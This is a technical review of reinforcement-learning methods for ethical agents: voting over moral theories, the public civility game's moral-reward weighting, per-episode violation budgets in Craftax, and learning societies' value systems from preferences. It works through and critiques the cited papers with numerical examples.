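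| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The compromise wins. Variance voting can also take the stakes into account because it averages the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so a decision that affects many people produces stronger votes than one that affects few.

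Ecoffet and Lehman exposed a different flaw in variance voting by adding a "doomsday" button to the ordinary trolley problem. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory would ever favor it. Suppose ten people are on the main track and one is on the other, and the credence in utilitarianism is 60%.

| | Utilitarian support for diverting | Deontological support for doing nothing | Choice |
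|---|---|---|---|
| Without the button | 0.6 × 9 / 4.5 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.8 | Divert |
| With the button | 0.6 × 9 / 138.9 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 1 / 4.5 = 0.09 | Do nothing |

The button spreads the utilitarian scores much further apart, so the nine extra deaths have almost no effect on the result. This violates Arrow's condition that irrelevant options shouldn't change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman could delete the button, since both theories rank it last, but they don't see how to extend this to harder cases. The flaw seems serious because real agents always have terrible options. A car can nearly always drive into a crowd, and its moral choices shouldn't depend on whether the designer remembered to list that action.

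Ecoffet and Lehman don't say which method is best, and they expect the right one to vary with the setting. They also mention asking experts to put the theories on a common scale. That would avoid the problems with voting, but the experts would have to decide how the theories' scales compare, and voting was attractive because it avoided that question.

### Credences that depend on the situation

A moral theory can be plausible in general but unreliable in a particular case. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. By utilitarian standards, saving the insulin is better if the blockade lasts, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. A rule to help people in immediate danger doesn't require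 that prediction.

Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each action. The robot starts with 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. For the left room, they give the utilitarian evaluation a reliability of 0.1. One of their methods caps the credence at the reliability, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, and then rescales the two numbers to add up to one, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay the same. Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and deontology scores them 0 and 3, so the totals are

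left: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
right: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The robot saves the patient, but it would also have done so with the original credences, because the left room then scores only 0.6. The deontological score of 3 determines the choice. Szabo and Modgil do not specify where such scores come from.

Adjusting credences by action can also make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks lower, and they prove this for a wide class of methods. In their example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another form scores them 4 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. If the adjusted credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the left room totals 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot goes right.

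Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within the parts of the data reverses in the whole. They illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher rate in four of the six largest departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison seems to weaken their defense, because most people who hear the explanation trust the figures for the departments, and the equivalent here would be to trust the individual theories, which agree. The right room is chosen only because the adjustment gives more weight to a theory that happens to use bigger numbers. If the robot doubts its forecast about the blockade, it would be more natural to lower the expected value of the insulin and leave the credences alone.

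Szabo and Modgil are right, though, that surveys of people's moral views use simplified cases, and that a robot in a burning building shouldn't apply the answers unchanged.

### Acting on reasons

Voting among theories still assigns a number to each action. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward allows for only one kind of moral reason, while people recognise many. Their example is someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The child's danger outweighs the promise, but the promise still explains why an apology is due. They argue we should welcome systems that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons for and against it.

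Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds an agent along these lines. It delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into dangerous water or find people who have already fallen in. The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which lead from a fact to a duty unless something more important intervenes:

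- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

A ranking of the rules settles conflicts between them. A "shield" then blocks actions that would break a prohibition, while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning carries out required rescues.

The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. Suppose the agent walks past a drowning person because it has no rule about people in water. The judge tells it that the person's danger was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds this as a rule. The judge can correct the agent's ranking in the same way. Because a rule applies wherever the same facts hold, one correction can cover many situations, while a change to a reward may not.

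In Dargasz's first experiments, a prototype learned its duties from feedback and acted on them, and it compared well with an agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards. This evidence is preliminary. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments did not test feedback from people, who may disagree or change their minds. The agent also has to make mistakes to learn, such as letting someone drown, so its early training belongs in a simulation.

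Making an agent's reasons explicit doesn't make them good. Dargasz gives the example of an agent that ranks rescue above the ban on pushing and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to reach another in the water. Dargasz calls this arguably sound, but many people would find it appalling, and a sensible answer surely depends on how likely each person is to drown. The rules as described ignore these probabilities, which Dargasz discusses as a weakness. But anyone can read the ranking and see what is wrong with it, which is much harder with a trained network.

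### Writing the context and trusting the model

Every method so far depends on someone writing down what matters. Svegliato and colleagues urge developers to consult a range of people and to publish the system's moral requirements and limits. For example, if a car's ethical context covers pedestrians but not wildlife, the developer should disclose this in the owner's manual. This is good advice, but developers still choose the requirements.

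*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on work that collects social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules for a system and turns them into a formal, consistent set. A separate program monitors the system while it runs and steers it away from states that break the rules. Because the rules are separate from the system, developers can change them easily. That would suit norms learned by watching people, since those norms also change. It also makes the rules easy to weaken, so it matters who has permission to edit them.

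The planner's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose pedestrians are more common than the developer thought, and the true penalty on the fast route is 6. A car that takes this route on a third of trips then has an average penalty of 2, twice the tolerance, although the planner still calculates 1. The planner also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current state, but a real car can't see a child behind a parked van.

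### How quickly the calculations grow

Exact planning becomes impractical as the model gets more detailed. The linear program has a count for every combination of state and action, and each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so twenty such facts can give about a million states and thirty can give about a billion.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, shows that the difficulty extends beyond one planner's design. Even an agent that could look up the exact moral value of any plan would have to find the best one, and a plan's value may depend on how its actions combine and on their order.

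| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |

Finding the best policy is harder when the agent can't observe everything. If the number of steps is limited, the problem is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers expect such problems to take impractically long in the worst case. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Using rules doesn't fully avoid these difficulties. Stenseke finds that reasoning about general rules and their interactions is often intractable too.

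Stenseke correctly concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the results concern the worst case, and Stenseke accepts that small problems and problems with a helpful structure can be manageable. People don't make perfect moral calculations either. For a planner with a moral constraint, it makes sense to simplify the route before the moral check, because an approximate route may take a few minutes longer, while an approximate check may let through a policy that the principle forbids.

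Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that limited computing power forces a trade-off between how many beings an agent considers and how thoroughly it reasons about the effects on them. They treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for different conditions rather than rival accounts of moral truth. A car with half a second to react might then follow a simple rule, while a hospital planning next year's budget could compare consequences in detail. But a developer who saves time by considering fewer beings still has to decide whom to leave out, and the choice that takes the least computation may be unfair.

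## A separate moral reward: the public civility game

Svegliato and colleagues keep morality out of their planner's reward. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) include it in the reward, but first calculate how much weight it needs. Their agent then learns by ordinary trial and error. If several conditions hold, the policy that earns the most reward is also ethical.

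The public civility game is a small simulated world used to demonstrate the method. Two agents walk to work every day, and the one on the left finds rubbish blocking its path. Throwing the rubbish aside is quick, but it hurts the other agent if the rubbish lands on that agent. Carrying it to a bin is safe but slower. Only the left agent learns. The other walks towards its own workplace, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

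### Turning a value into rewards

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value as a set of norms together with a score for actions, from −1 for very blameworthy to 1 for very praiseworthy. They include the scores because a list of duties and prohibitions would leave out good acts that go beyond duty, such as giving to charity. Civility's only norm in this game forbids hitting the other agent with rubbish. Hitting the agent scores −1 and using the bin scores 1.

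The moral reward at each step is

moral reward = −(number of norms broken) + (score of the action, if positive)

The agent therefore loses 1 point for hitting someone with the rubbish, gains 1 for putting it in the bin and gets 0 for throwing it where nobody is standing. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted also get 0, because the researchers don't want to restrict the agent further. A separate task reward gives the agent 20 for reaching the workplace and −1 for every other step.

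A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible. The method looks for the ethical policy with the highest task return. The philosophy behind this definition treats acts beyond duty as optional, yet an agent that harmlessly throws the rubbish aside does not count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues admit that the definition may seem too restrictive, but say the guarantee requires it.

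### The smallest sufficient weight

The agent maximises a weighted sum, task return + w × moral return, and the designer has to choose w. Only three policies are ever best for some positive weight:

| Policy | Behaviour | Task return | Moral return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the rubbish aside at once | 4.67 | −0.5 |
| Norm-abiding | Never hits anyone, but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 |
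| Ethical | Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The discount factor is 0.7 per step. The unethical returns fit an agent that arrives on the fourth step, since −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Its rubbish hits the other agent half the time, which gives −0.5. The ethical returns fit an agent that uses the bin on the fifth step, when a point counts for 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and arrives on the sixth. The norm-abiding returns fit an agent that arrives on the fifth step, using the bin half the time and otherwise throwing the rubbish aside harmlessly.

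The best policy changes at the weights where two totals are equal:

unethical and norm-abiding: 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 3.24 / 0.62 ≈ 5.2

norm-abiding and ethical: 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

| Moral weight | Unethical total | Norm-abiding total | Ethical total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.43 | 0.59 | Unethical |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.79 | 1.31 | Unethical |
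| 6 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.03 | Norm-abiding |
| 7 | 1.17 | 2.27 | 2.27 | Tie |
| 7.1 | 1.12 | 2.28 | 2.29 | Ethical |
| 10 | −0.33 | 2.63 | 2.99 | Ethical |

Any weight above 7 will do, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, and within 1,500 rounds it settled on the ethical policy. (The paper later gives the weight as 0.71 and the ethical policy's moral return as 2.4, which are misprints for 7.1 and 0.24.)

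The weight has to be high partly because the agent gets its praise late, when a point is worth only 0.24 after discounting, so the result doesn't mean that civility is seven times as important as getting to work. If the discount were 0.9 and the three policies took the same steps, a weight of 3.6 would be enough.

### Why a sufficient weight exists

We can plot each policy as a point, with its task return on the horizontal axis and its moral return on the vertical axis, and stretch a rubber band around all the points. Each corner on the upper right of the band is a policy that is best for some pair of positive weights. Researchers in this field call these policies the convex hull. A policy inside the band is not best for any weights, which is why no weighted sum could select the balanced (4, 4) compromise between speed and comfort.

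The ethical policy can't have this problem. It has the highest moral return of all, so it sits at the very top of the band, and if several policies tie for the top, it is the one furthest to the right. To beat a rival with a higher task return, the weight must satisfy

w > (rival's task return − ethical task return) / (ethical moral return − rival's moral return)

In the civility game, this ratio is 5.5 for the unethical policy and 7 for the norm-abiding one. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and random policies only mix their returns, so there is a largest ratio, and any weight above it works. In practice, the method only has to compare the ethical policy with the policy on the hull that has the next-highest moral return.

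The argument can fail when the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose it can be rude to any degree x between 0 and 1, and doing so gains it x points on the task but loses it x² moral points. The weight needed to deter that rudeness is x / x² = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, so no finite weight stops the agent from being very slightly rude.

The proof also requires ethical behaviour to be possible. Suppose the agent could bin two extra pieces of rubbish only by breaking the norm once. It would lose 1 moral point for the violation and gain 2 for the rubbish. The policy with the most praise would therefore break a norm, and no policy would count as ethical. The calculation would still produce a weight, and the agent would learn to break the norm. The designer would get no warning unless they checked the norms separately.

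### Testing the guarantee

The guarantee is only as good as the moral reward. If the simulated agent could tip out the bin and fill it again, it would earn moral reward each time, and the method would count endless refilling as the most ethical policy. Raising the moral weight would strengthen the incentive to do this.

The method also needs an accurate model of the world to calculate the convex hull. Suppose the bin is one step further away than the designer thought, so that the agent receives the praise and reaches work a step later. Repeating the calculation with the step counts above gives a minimum weight of 17 instead of 7. An agent trained in this world with a weight of 7.1 would throw the rubbish aside whenever it could do so harmlessly.

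Finally, the agent has to find the best policy. Q-learning will do so in a small problem with enough training, but an agent that uses a neural network may stop at a policy that is only nearly the best. At a weight of 7.1, the norm-abiding policy's total is within 1% of the ethical policy's, so a nearly best policy may not be ethical. The agent is also free to hit people while it is learning, and will sometimes do so.

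A larger weight would help with the last two problems. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest one because they aim to change the original environment as little as possible. That seems a weak reason to accept such a thin margin in a simulation, where a weight of 20 is as easy to use as 7.1. Very large weights may slow learning, though, by obscuring differences in the task reward.

### Ranking several values

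Most real tasks involve more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, February 2026) extended the method to a ranked list of values. The list includes the agent's own goal as the value of "achievement". An ethical policy does as well as possible on the top value, then as well as possible on the second without losing anything on the first, and so on down the list.

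An earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, proves that a weighted sum can reproduce any such ranking in a finite problem. The proof starts with the two lowest values and finds a large enough weight for the higher one. It then treats the weighted pair as a single reward, adds the next value up and repeats the step. The weights don't have to be very unequal. In one example with three values and four actions, weights of 4, 3 and 1 are enough.

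The workshop paper's main example is a car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last. The car earns 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step, and each collision or bump scores −10 on its own value. Of the 14 policies on the convex hull, these two matter most:

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
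|---|---|---|---|
| Best for achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A linear program found weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, the ethical policy scores 6 and the other policy scores −9.1. A car trained by Q-learning learned the ethical policy.

These weights are odd because safety ranks above comfort but has the lower weight. If the paper lists the weights in the same order as the rewards, the car loses 7.5 points for a bump and 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The guarantee still holds, since the car can avoid both in the simulated town. But if roadworks forced it to choose between them, it would hit the pedestrian. The weights reproduce the ranking only in the world the designer calculated them for, so any other world would need new weights.

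The linear program is supposed to find small weights by minimising the ethical policy's weighted total. In this example that total is always 6, because the policy scores 0 on comfort and safety. Much larger weights would therefore solve the program equally well, and a designer could give safety a weight of 100.

A strict ranking also allows no trade-offs, so even a tiny risk of a collision could keep the car at home, just as a ban on collisions would.

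Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the use of several moral rewards but object to giving them a fixed ranking. In their example, saving the drowning child matters more than keeping the dinner promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. A designer could partly answer this objection by making the rewards depend on the situation, so that breaking a promise to deliver medicine counts as a harm. But then most of the moral judgment would be in the rewards, and the ranking would settle few decisions.

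Their other objection is that achievement isn't a moral value. Under the method, it can't rank first but can rank above some of the moral values, so the agent would sometimes learn to behave less morally in order to do its task better. Putting achievement last avoids this, as in the car example, but then the smallest moral gain outweighs any loss on the task.

### The cost of adding values

The researchers measured computing time on an artificial grid world with one dimension per value. These are the averages for a grid seven squares long in every dimension:

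| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value also makes the world seven times larger, which explains part of the increase. But the time per state rises too, about ninefold from four values to seven. The researchers tried 64 combinations of grid size and number of values, and 13 of them took more than 10 hours.

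Computing the convex hull takes almost all of the time, and the remaining steps take milliseconds. If people change the ranking, the designer can keep the hull and recalculate the weights almost at once, but adding a value means starting again.

### Averages that hide bad episodes

A return is an average over episodes, but people are hurt in individual episodes. The unethical policy's moral return of −0.5 means that the agent hits somebody in half of its walks to work. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this problem in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. One of the paper's rules forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are an easy source of food.

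Suppose one agent kills a single cow in each of ten episodes, and another kills none in nine episodes and ten in the last. Both average one violation per episode, so a weighted sum gives them the same score if they earn the same game points. Singh and colleagues instead calculate a score for every episode and average the scores. With a budget of one violation, the score is

score = R × σ(12 × (1.5 − v)) − v

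R is the episode's game points, v is the number of violations and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. The curve acts as a gate that lets through almost all the game points at one violation and almost none at two. An episode with 35 game points scores 35 with no violations, 33.9 with one and −1.9 with two. The agent with one violation in every episode averages 33.9, and the agent with one terrible episode averages 30.5.

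Singh and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties, weighted sums and a method that adjusts the penalty during training until the average number of violations is within a budget. All four achieved much the same trade-off between average game points and average violations. The spread of violations differed, as shown by about 2,400 episodes for each of three agents that earned similar numbers of points:

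| Training method | Average game points | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a budget for each episode needs a count of the violations it has already committed. Giving this count to an agent trained on a weighted sum didn't produce the same result, which suggests that the scoring method made the difference.

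The weighted-sum agent killed almost twice as often on average, so it would have worse episodes under any scoring method. This makes the comparison with it less fair than it looks. Singh and colleagues think the comparison favours the weighted sum because that agent earned more points, but it earned them by killing more. The comparison between the two budgets is better, and the difference there is small. The difference was much larger under a rule against cutting too much wood. The agent with a budget for each episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with an average budget, though one of the three training runs in that experiment failed.

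Staying within the budget is also a modest achievement, because the budget allowed even the most successful agent to kill something in roughly half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%). For a designer who wants no killing at all, ordinary penalties did nearly as well as the strictest per-episode score, with violations in about 1% of episodes and slightly more game points. An agent can't commit fewer than zero violations, so an average of zero means that no episode had any. An average can hide violations when the designer accepts a low but nonzero one, or adds praise to penalties so that good deeds cancel out harm.

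Singh and colleagues accept averages for things like energy use, where a saving today makes up for waste yesterday. They argue that harm is different because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. They are right, but good conduct later in the same episode doesn't undo it either. An episode is only a convenient unit, and splitting each one in half while keeping the same limit per episode would double the number of killings allowed.

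### Is one number enough?

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied the next year in *Scalar reward is not enough* (a scalar is a single number). The two papers partly address different questions, because an agent could become very capable by maximising one number and still behave badly.

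Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that a vector of rewards can produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single number. They add that an agent with a single reward needs retraining when people's priorities change, while an agent that has learned a set of policies can switch to another one straight away. In one system they describe, the agent detects that a user is displeased, apologises and picks a policy that fits its revised estimate of what the user wants. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* draws a parallel with low-impact reinforcement learning, which also gives an agent a safety objective separate from its main goal.

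The civility game supports the other side. Its designer starts with two rewards but combines them into one, task reward + 7.1 × moral reward, and the agent that learns from it behaves ethically. A single reward works even for the per-episode budget. Singh and colleagues give the agent its running totals and, at each step, reward it with the change in its score, so the penalty for a killing depends on the whole episode so far. An agent with 20 game points and one killing has a score of about 19. A second killing takes the score to about −2, so the agent immediately loses 21 points. With only 5 game points, it would lose about 6.

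A single reward cannot capture some preferences about averages, such as a preference for the planner's policy of taking the fast route on a third of trips. No weight makes such a mixture better than both pure policies, because its total reward always lies between theirs.

So one number is often enough for training once somebody has settled the trade-off. Separate rewards are most useful before then, when people need to see what each choice would sacrifice, and afterwards, when they may want to change the trade-off. If the designer keeps only the combined total, nobody can tell whether an agent's score fell because it was slow or because it hurt someone.

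### Choosing a different rule

A weighted sum works well when the designer wants an extreme, such as the policy with the highest moral return. It works badly when people want a compromise. Suppose the balanced example from the first section concerned two people instead of speed and comfort, with benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). Vamplew and colleagues describe two rules that would choose the last option:

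| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of ½ | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, with 0.8 on the worse-off person and 0.2 on the other | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nash welfare, the square root of the product | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The Gini rule gives more weight to whoever is worse off. The designer has to choose how much more, and with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 the rule would go back to favouring one person. Nash welfare needs no such choice, and multiplying one person's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its ranking of the options, which helps when nobody knows how to compare two people's scales. But the ranking depends heavily on what counts as zero, since a policy that gives one person nothing scores zero however much it gives the other.

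Thresholds suit cases in which a limited amount of something is tolerable and any more is not, as with the budget in Craftax. They also concentrate the penalty on the first violation over the limit. Under the per-episode score, a second violation takes almost 36 points from an agent with 35 game points, while a third takes about one. An agent that breaks the budget by accident then has little reason to avoid more violations. This didn't cause trouble in the killing experiment, where the agent with a one-violation budget never committed three violations, but a designer could avoid the risk by penalizing every further violation heavily.

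Singh and colleagues also tried fitting a scoring rule to pairwise comparisons, which they generated from their own rule. The fitted rule worked when the data included episodes with many violations. When no episode had more than one violation, the fitted rule could give three violations a higher score than one. Since they already knew the rule they wanted, writing it down was simpler and safer.

Rules of this kind make training harder because standard algorithms need adapting to apply them to the totals for an episode or a policy, rather than to the reward at each step. Vamplew and colleagues add that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four. One well-known psychological theory has ten basic values, and giving every affected person a separate objective would require far more objectives.

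The designer can also avoid choosing a rule in advance. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, proposes this for organisations such as fire departments, which need protocols that respect several conflicting values. The method computes every Pareto-efficient trade-off and lets the organisation's decision-makers pick the protocol they prefer. Their options include compromises inside the convex hull, which no weights would select. This gives them many policies to compare, since the car example had 14 on its convex hull with only three values, and the full set of efficient policies is usually larger.

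## Learning the value systems of a whole society

A fire department choosing among many protocols with different trade-offs first needs to know what its members care about. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns this from people's comparisons between options. It sorts people into groups with similar priorities and trains a policy for each group. The designer has to name the relevant values in advance, but doesn't have to write any rewards or weights.

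### What a value means and how much it matters

The algorithm learns what each value means and how much each group cares about it. It represents a value's meaning as a reward for every action in every state, and the whole society shares one reward vector. For each group, it learns weights on the values that add up to one. A person's value system is the ranking of behaviours that results from the weighted sum of the rewards.

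In the first test, simulated firefighters in a burning building have two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. They agree on how professional each action is and differ only in how much weight they give professionalism. Containing the fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while attacking it aggressively before the equipment is ready scores 0.3 and 0.7. A firefighter prefers containment only if they put more than half the weight on professionalism. Once the equipment is ready, attacking scores 0.6 and 0.7, and a firefighter prefers containment only if that weight is above 0.71.

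### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm can't group people before it knows their priorities, and it can't fit a group's weights before it knows who belongs to the group. It deals with this by guessing one, using the guess to improve the other, and repeating. The first guess comes from a fixed set of comparisons and an earlier version of the algorithm, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, designed for one-off decisions. The main loop then has five steps:

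1. The agent acts in the simulated world, following the weights of a randomly chosen group, and stores what happens.
2. At regular intervals, some of the people compare pairs of recent runs. For each pair, they say which run is better overall and which one better serves each value.
3. Each person joins the group whose weights best predict their overall choices.
4. The algorithm adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a run's total reward as its score. Errors about what a value means take priority over errors about people's overall choices. Groups with almost identical weights merge.
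5. The agent improves its policy by a form of Q-learning. A single neural network can serve every group because it takes the weights as an input.

The second step matters because a fixed set of comparisons may not cover what the agent does once it starts pursuing the learned rewards.

### Three measures of success

Suppose four firefighters each judge the same ten pairs of runs, and the algorithm sorts them into two groups.

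- Representativeness is the share of people's overall choices that their group's weights predict, averaged over people. If the weights predict 10, 9, 9 and 8 of the four firefighters' choices, it is 0.9.
- Coherence is the same kind of average for a single value. If the learned reward for professionalism matches 10, 10, 9 and 9 of their answers about which run was more professional, it is 0.95.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. If the two groups rank three of the ten pairs differently, it is 0.3. A low score suggests that some groups are redundant.

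More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The algorithm looks for the most coherent rewards it can find and then tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

In the example, this is 0.1 / 1.3 = 0.077. A third group that reduced conciseness to 0.1 would be worth adding if it raised representativeness above about 0.915. The formula therefore gives more weight to representing people well than to keeping the list of groups short.

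### Firefighters and cars

No human took part in either test. The firefighter test had 15 simulated people with five value systems. The other test used the car world from the previous section, with its values of achievement, safety and comfort, and had 28 simulated people with 14 value systems. The researchers compared the algorithm with its earlier version, which gets no feedback on the agent's own behaviour, and with a rival called PbMORL, which learns a reward vector from comparisons but doesn't look for groups. These are averages over ten runs:

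| Test | Measure | New algorithm | PbMORL | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Firefighters | Coherence (professionalism, proximity) | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.860, 0.858 |
| Firefighters | Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.163 |
| Firefighters | Largest loss | 0.17 | 1.24 | 46.65 |
| Car | Representativeness | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.771 |
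| Car | Coherence (achievement, safety, comfort) | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 |
| Car | Conciseness | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Car | Largest loss | 1.52 | 1.78 | 18.56 |

The largest loss is the most that anyone, whatever their weights, could lose by having to use one of the groups' policies instead of the best policy available.

Rewards can predict people's choices between existing runs very well and still train an agent to behave badly, as the earlier version's result on the firefighters shows. It predicted 91.5% of people's choices, almost as many as PbMORL, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. Good policies earn roughly 4 to 7.5 points on each value in this world, so a loss of 46.65 implies a total of around −40. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and pointless actions such as preparing equipment that is already prepared score −1,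 so the agent probably wasted most of its time.

PbMORL did as well or better on several measures. It had higher conciseness on the firefighters and nearly the same coherence on achievement in the car test. In the car test, its policies also covered slightly more of the possible trade-offs, with a hypervolume (the size of the region of outcomes that they match or beat) of 1.191 against 1.175. When each method could use all its candidate weights, not only those of the final groups, PbMORL's largest loss was also slightly smaller, at 1.10 against 1.15. These differences are small, as is the new algorithm's lead in representativeness on this test.

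The comparison of groups is a little unfair to PbMORL. The researchers gave it one candidate set of weights per person, spread evenly over all the possibilities, and then used their own algorithm's method to assign people to those sets. They also gave it more training steps to compensate for its lack of an initial set of comparisons.

High representativeness is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A fifth of the runs in the data came from an agent acting at random, so about a third of the pairs compared a purposeful run with a random one. Most people would choose the purposeful run whatever their priorities. And because representativeness is an average over people, it can be high even when the groups don't fit somebody. If the weights predicted 93% of the choices of 27 people and only half of the 28th person's, the score would still be 0.915.

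The algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups in the car test, where there were 14 value systems. The low count in the car test isn't necessarily a failure, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences, and in some runs two groups ended up with the same policy. A more practical problem is that only 47.1% of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly among the best possible, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL, although most of the algorithm's policies came close.

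### Whether people mean the same thing

All the simulated people in a test shared the same true rewards, so high coherence shows that the algorithm can recover a shared meaning when there is one, but not whether real people have one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect near-consensus in many fields, such as medicine. In the 2025 paper, they draw on sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons to argue that people absorb values from their society and then decide which ones to endorse. This argument supports a shared vocabulary better than it supports shared meanings.

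Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give a counterexample in *Finding our common moral values*. Two people may both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. Suppose a town splits evenly on this. When two policies differ only in how many residents carry guns, no single reward for security can match more than half of the answers, so coherence on those pairs would be about 0.5. The designer would at least learn that the assumption of a shared interpretation had failed. But the algorithm could still only fit one reward to both camps, and Abia and colleagues point out that a merged interpretation may match nobody's.

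Measuring coherence on a small sample before training would make sense. If coherence is low, splitting "security" into two values with clearer names might help.

### Whether priorities are weights

The simulated people were also designed to have priorities that were weighted sums, unlike half of the people in the kidney interviews. A firefighter who would never enter a building without equipment, however many people were inside, would be just as hard to fit with a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using different weights in different circumstances, which would keep the model readable. For example, a driver might care mostly about speed on the motorway and mostly about pollution in a crowded neighbourhood.

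Even when the model fits, the weights are easy to misread. A companion paper by the same group, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has an example with two car routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
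| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still prefers the slower, cleaner route. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would prefer the city centre with the same weights.

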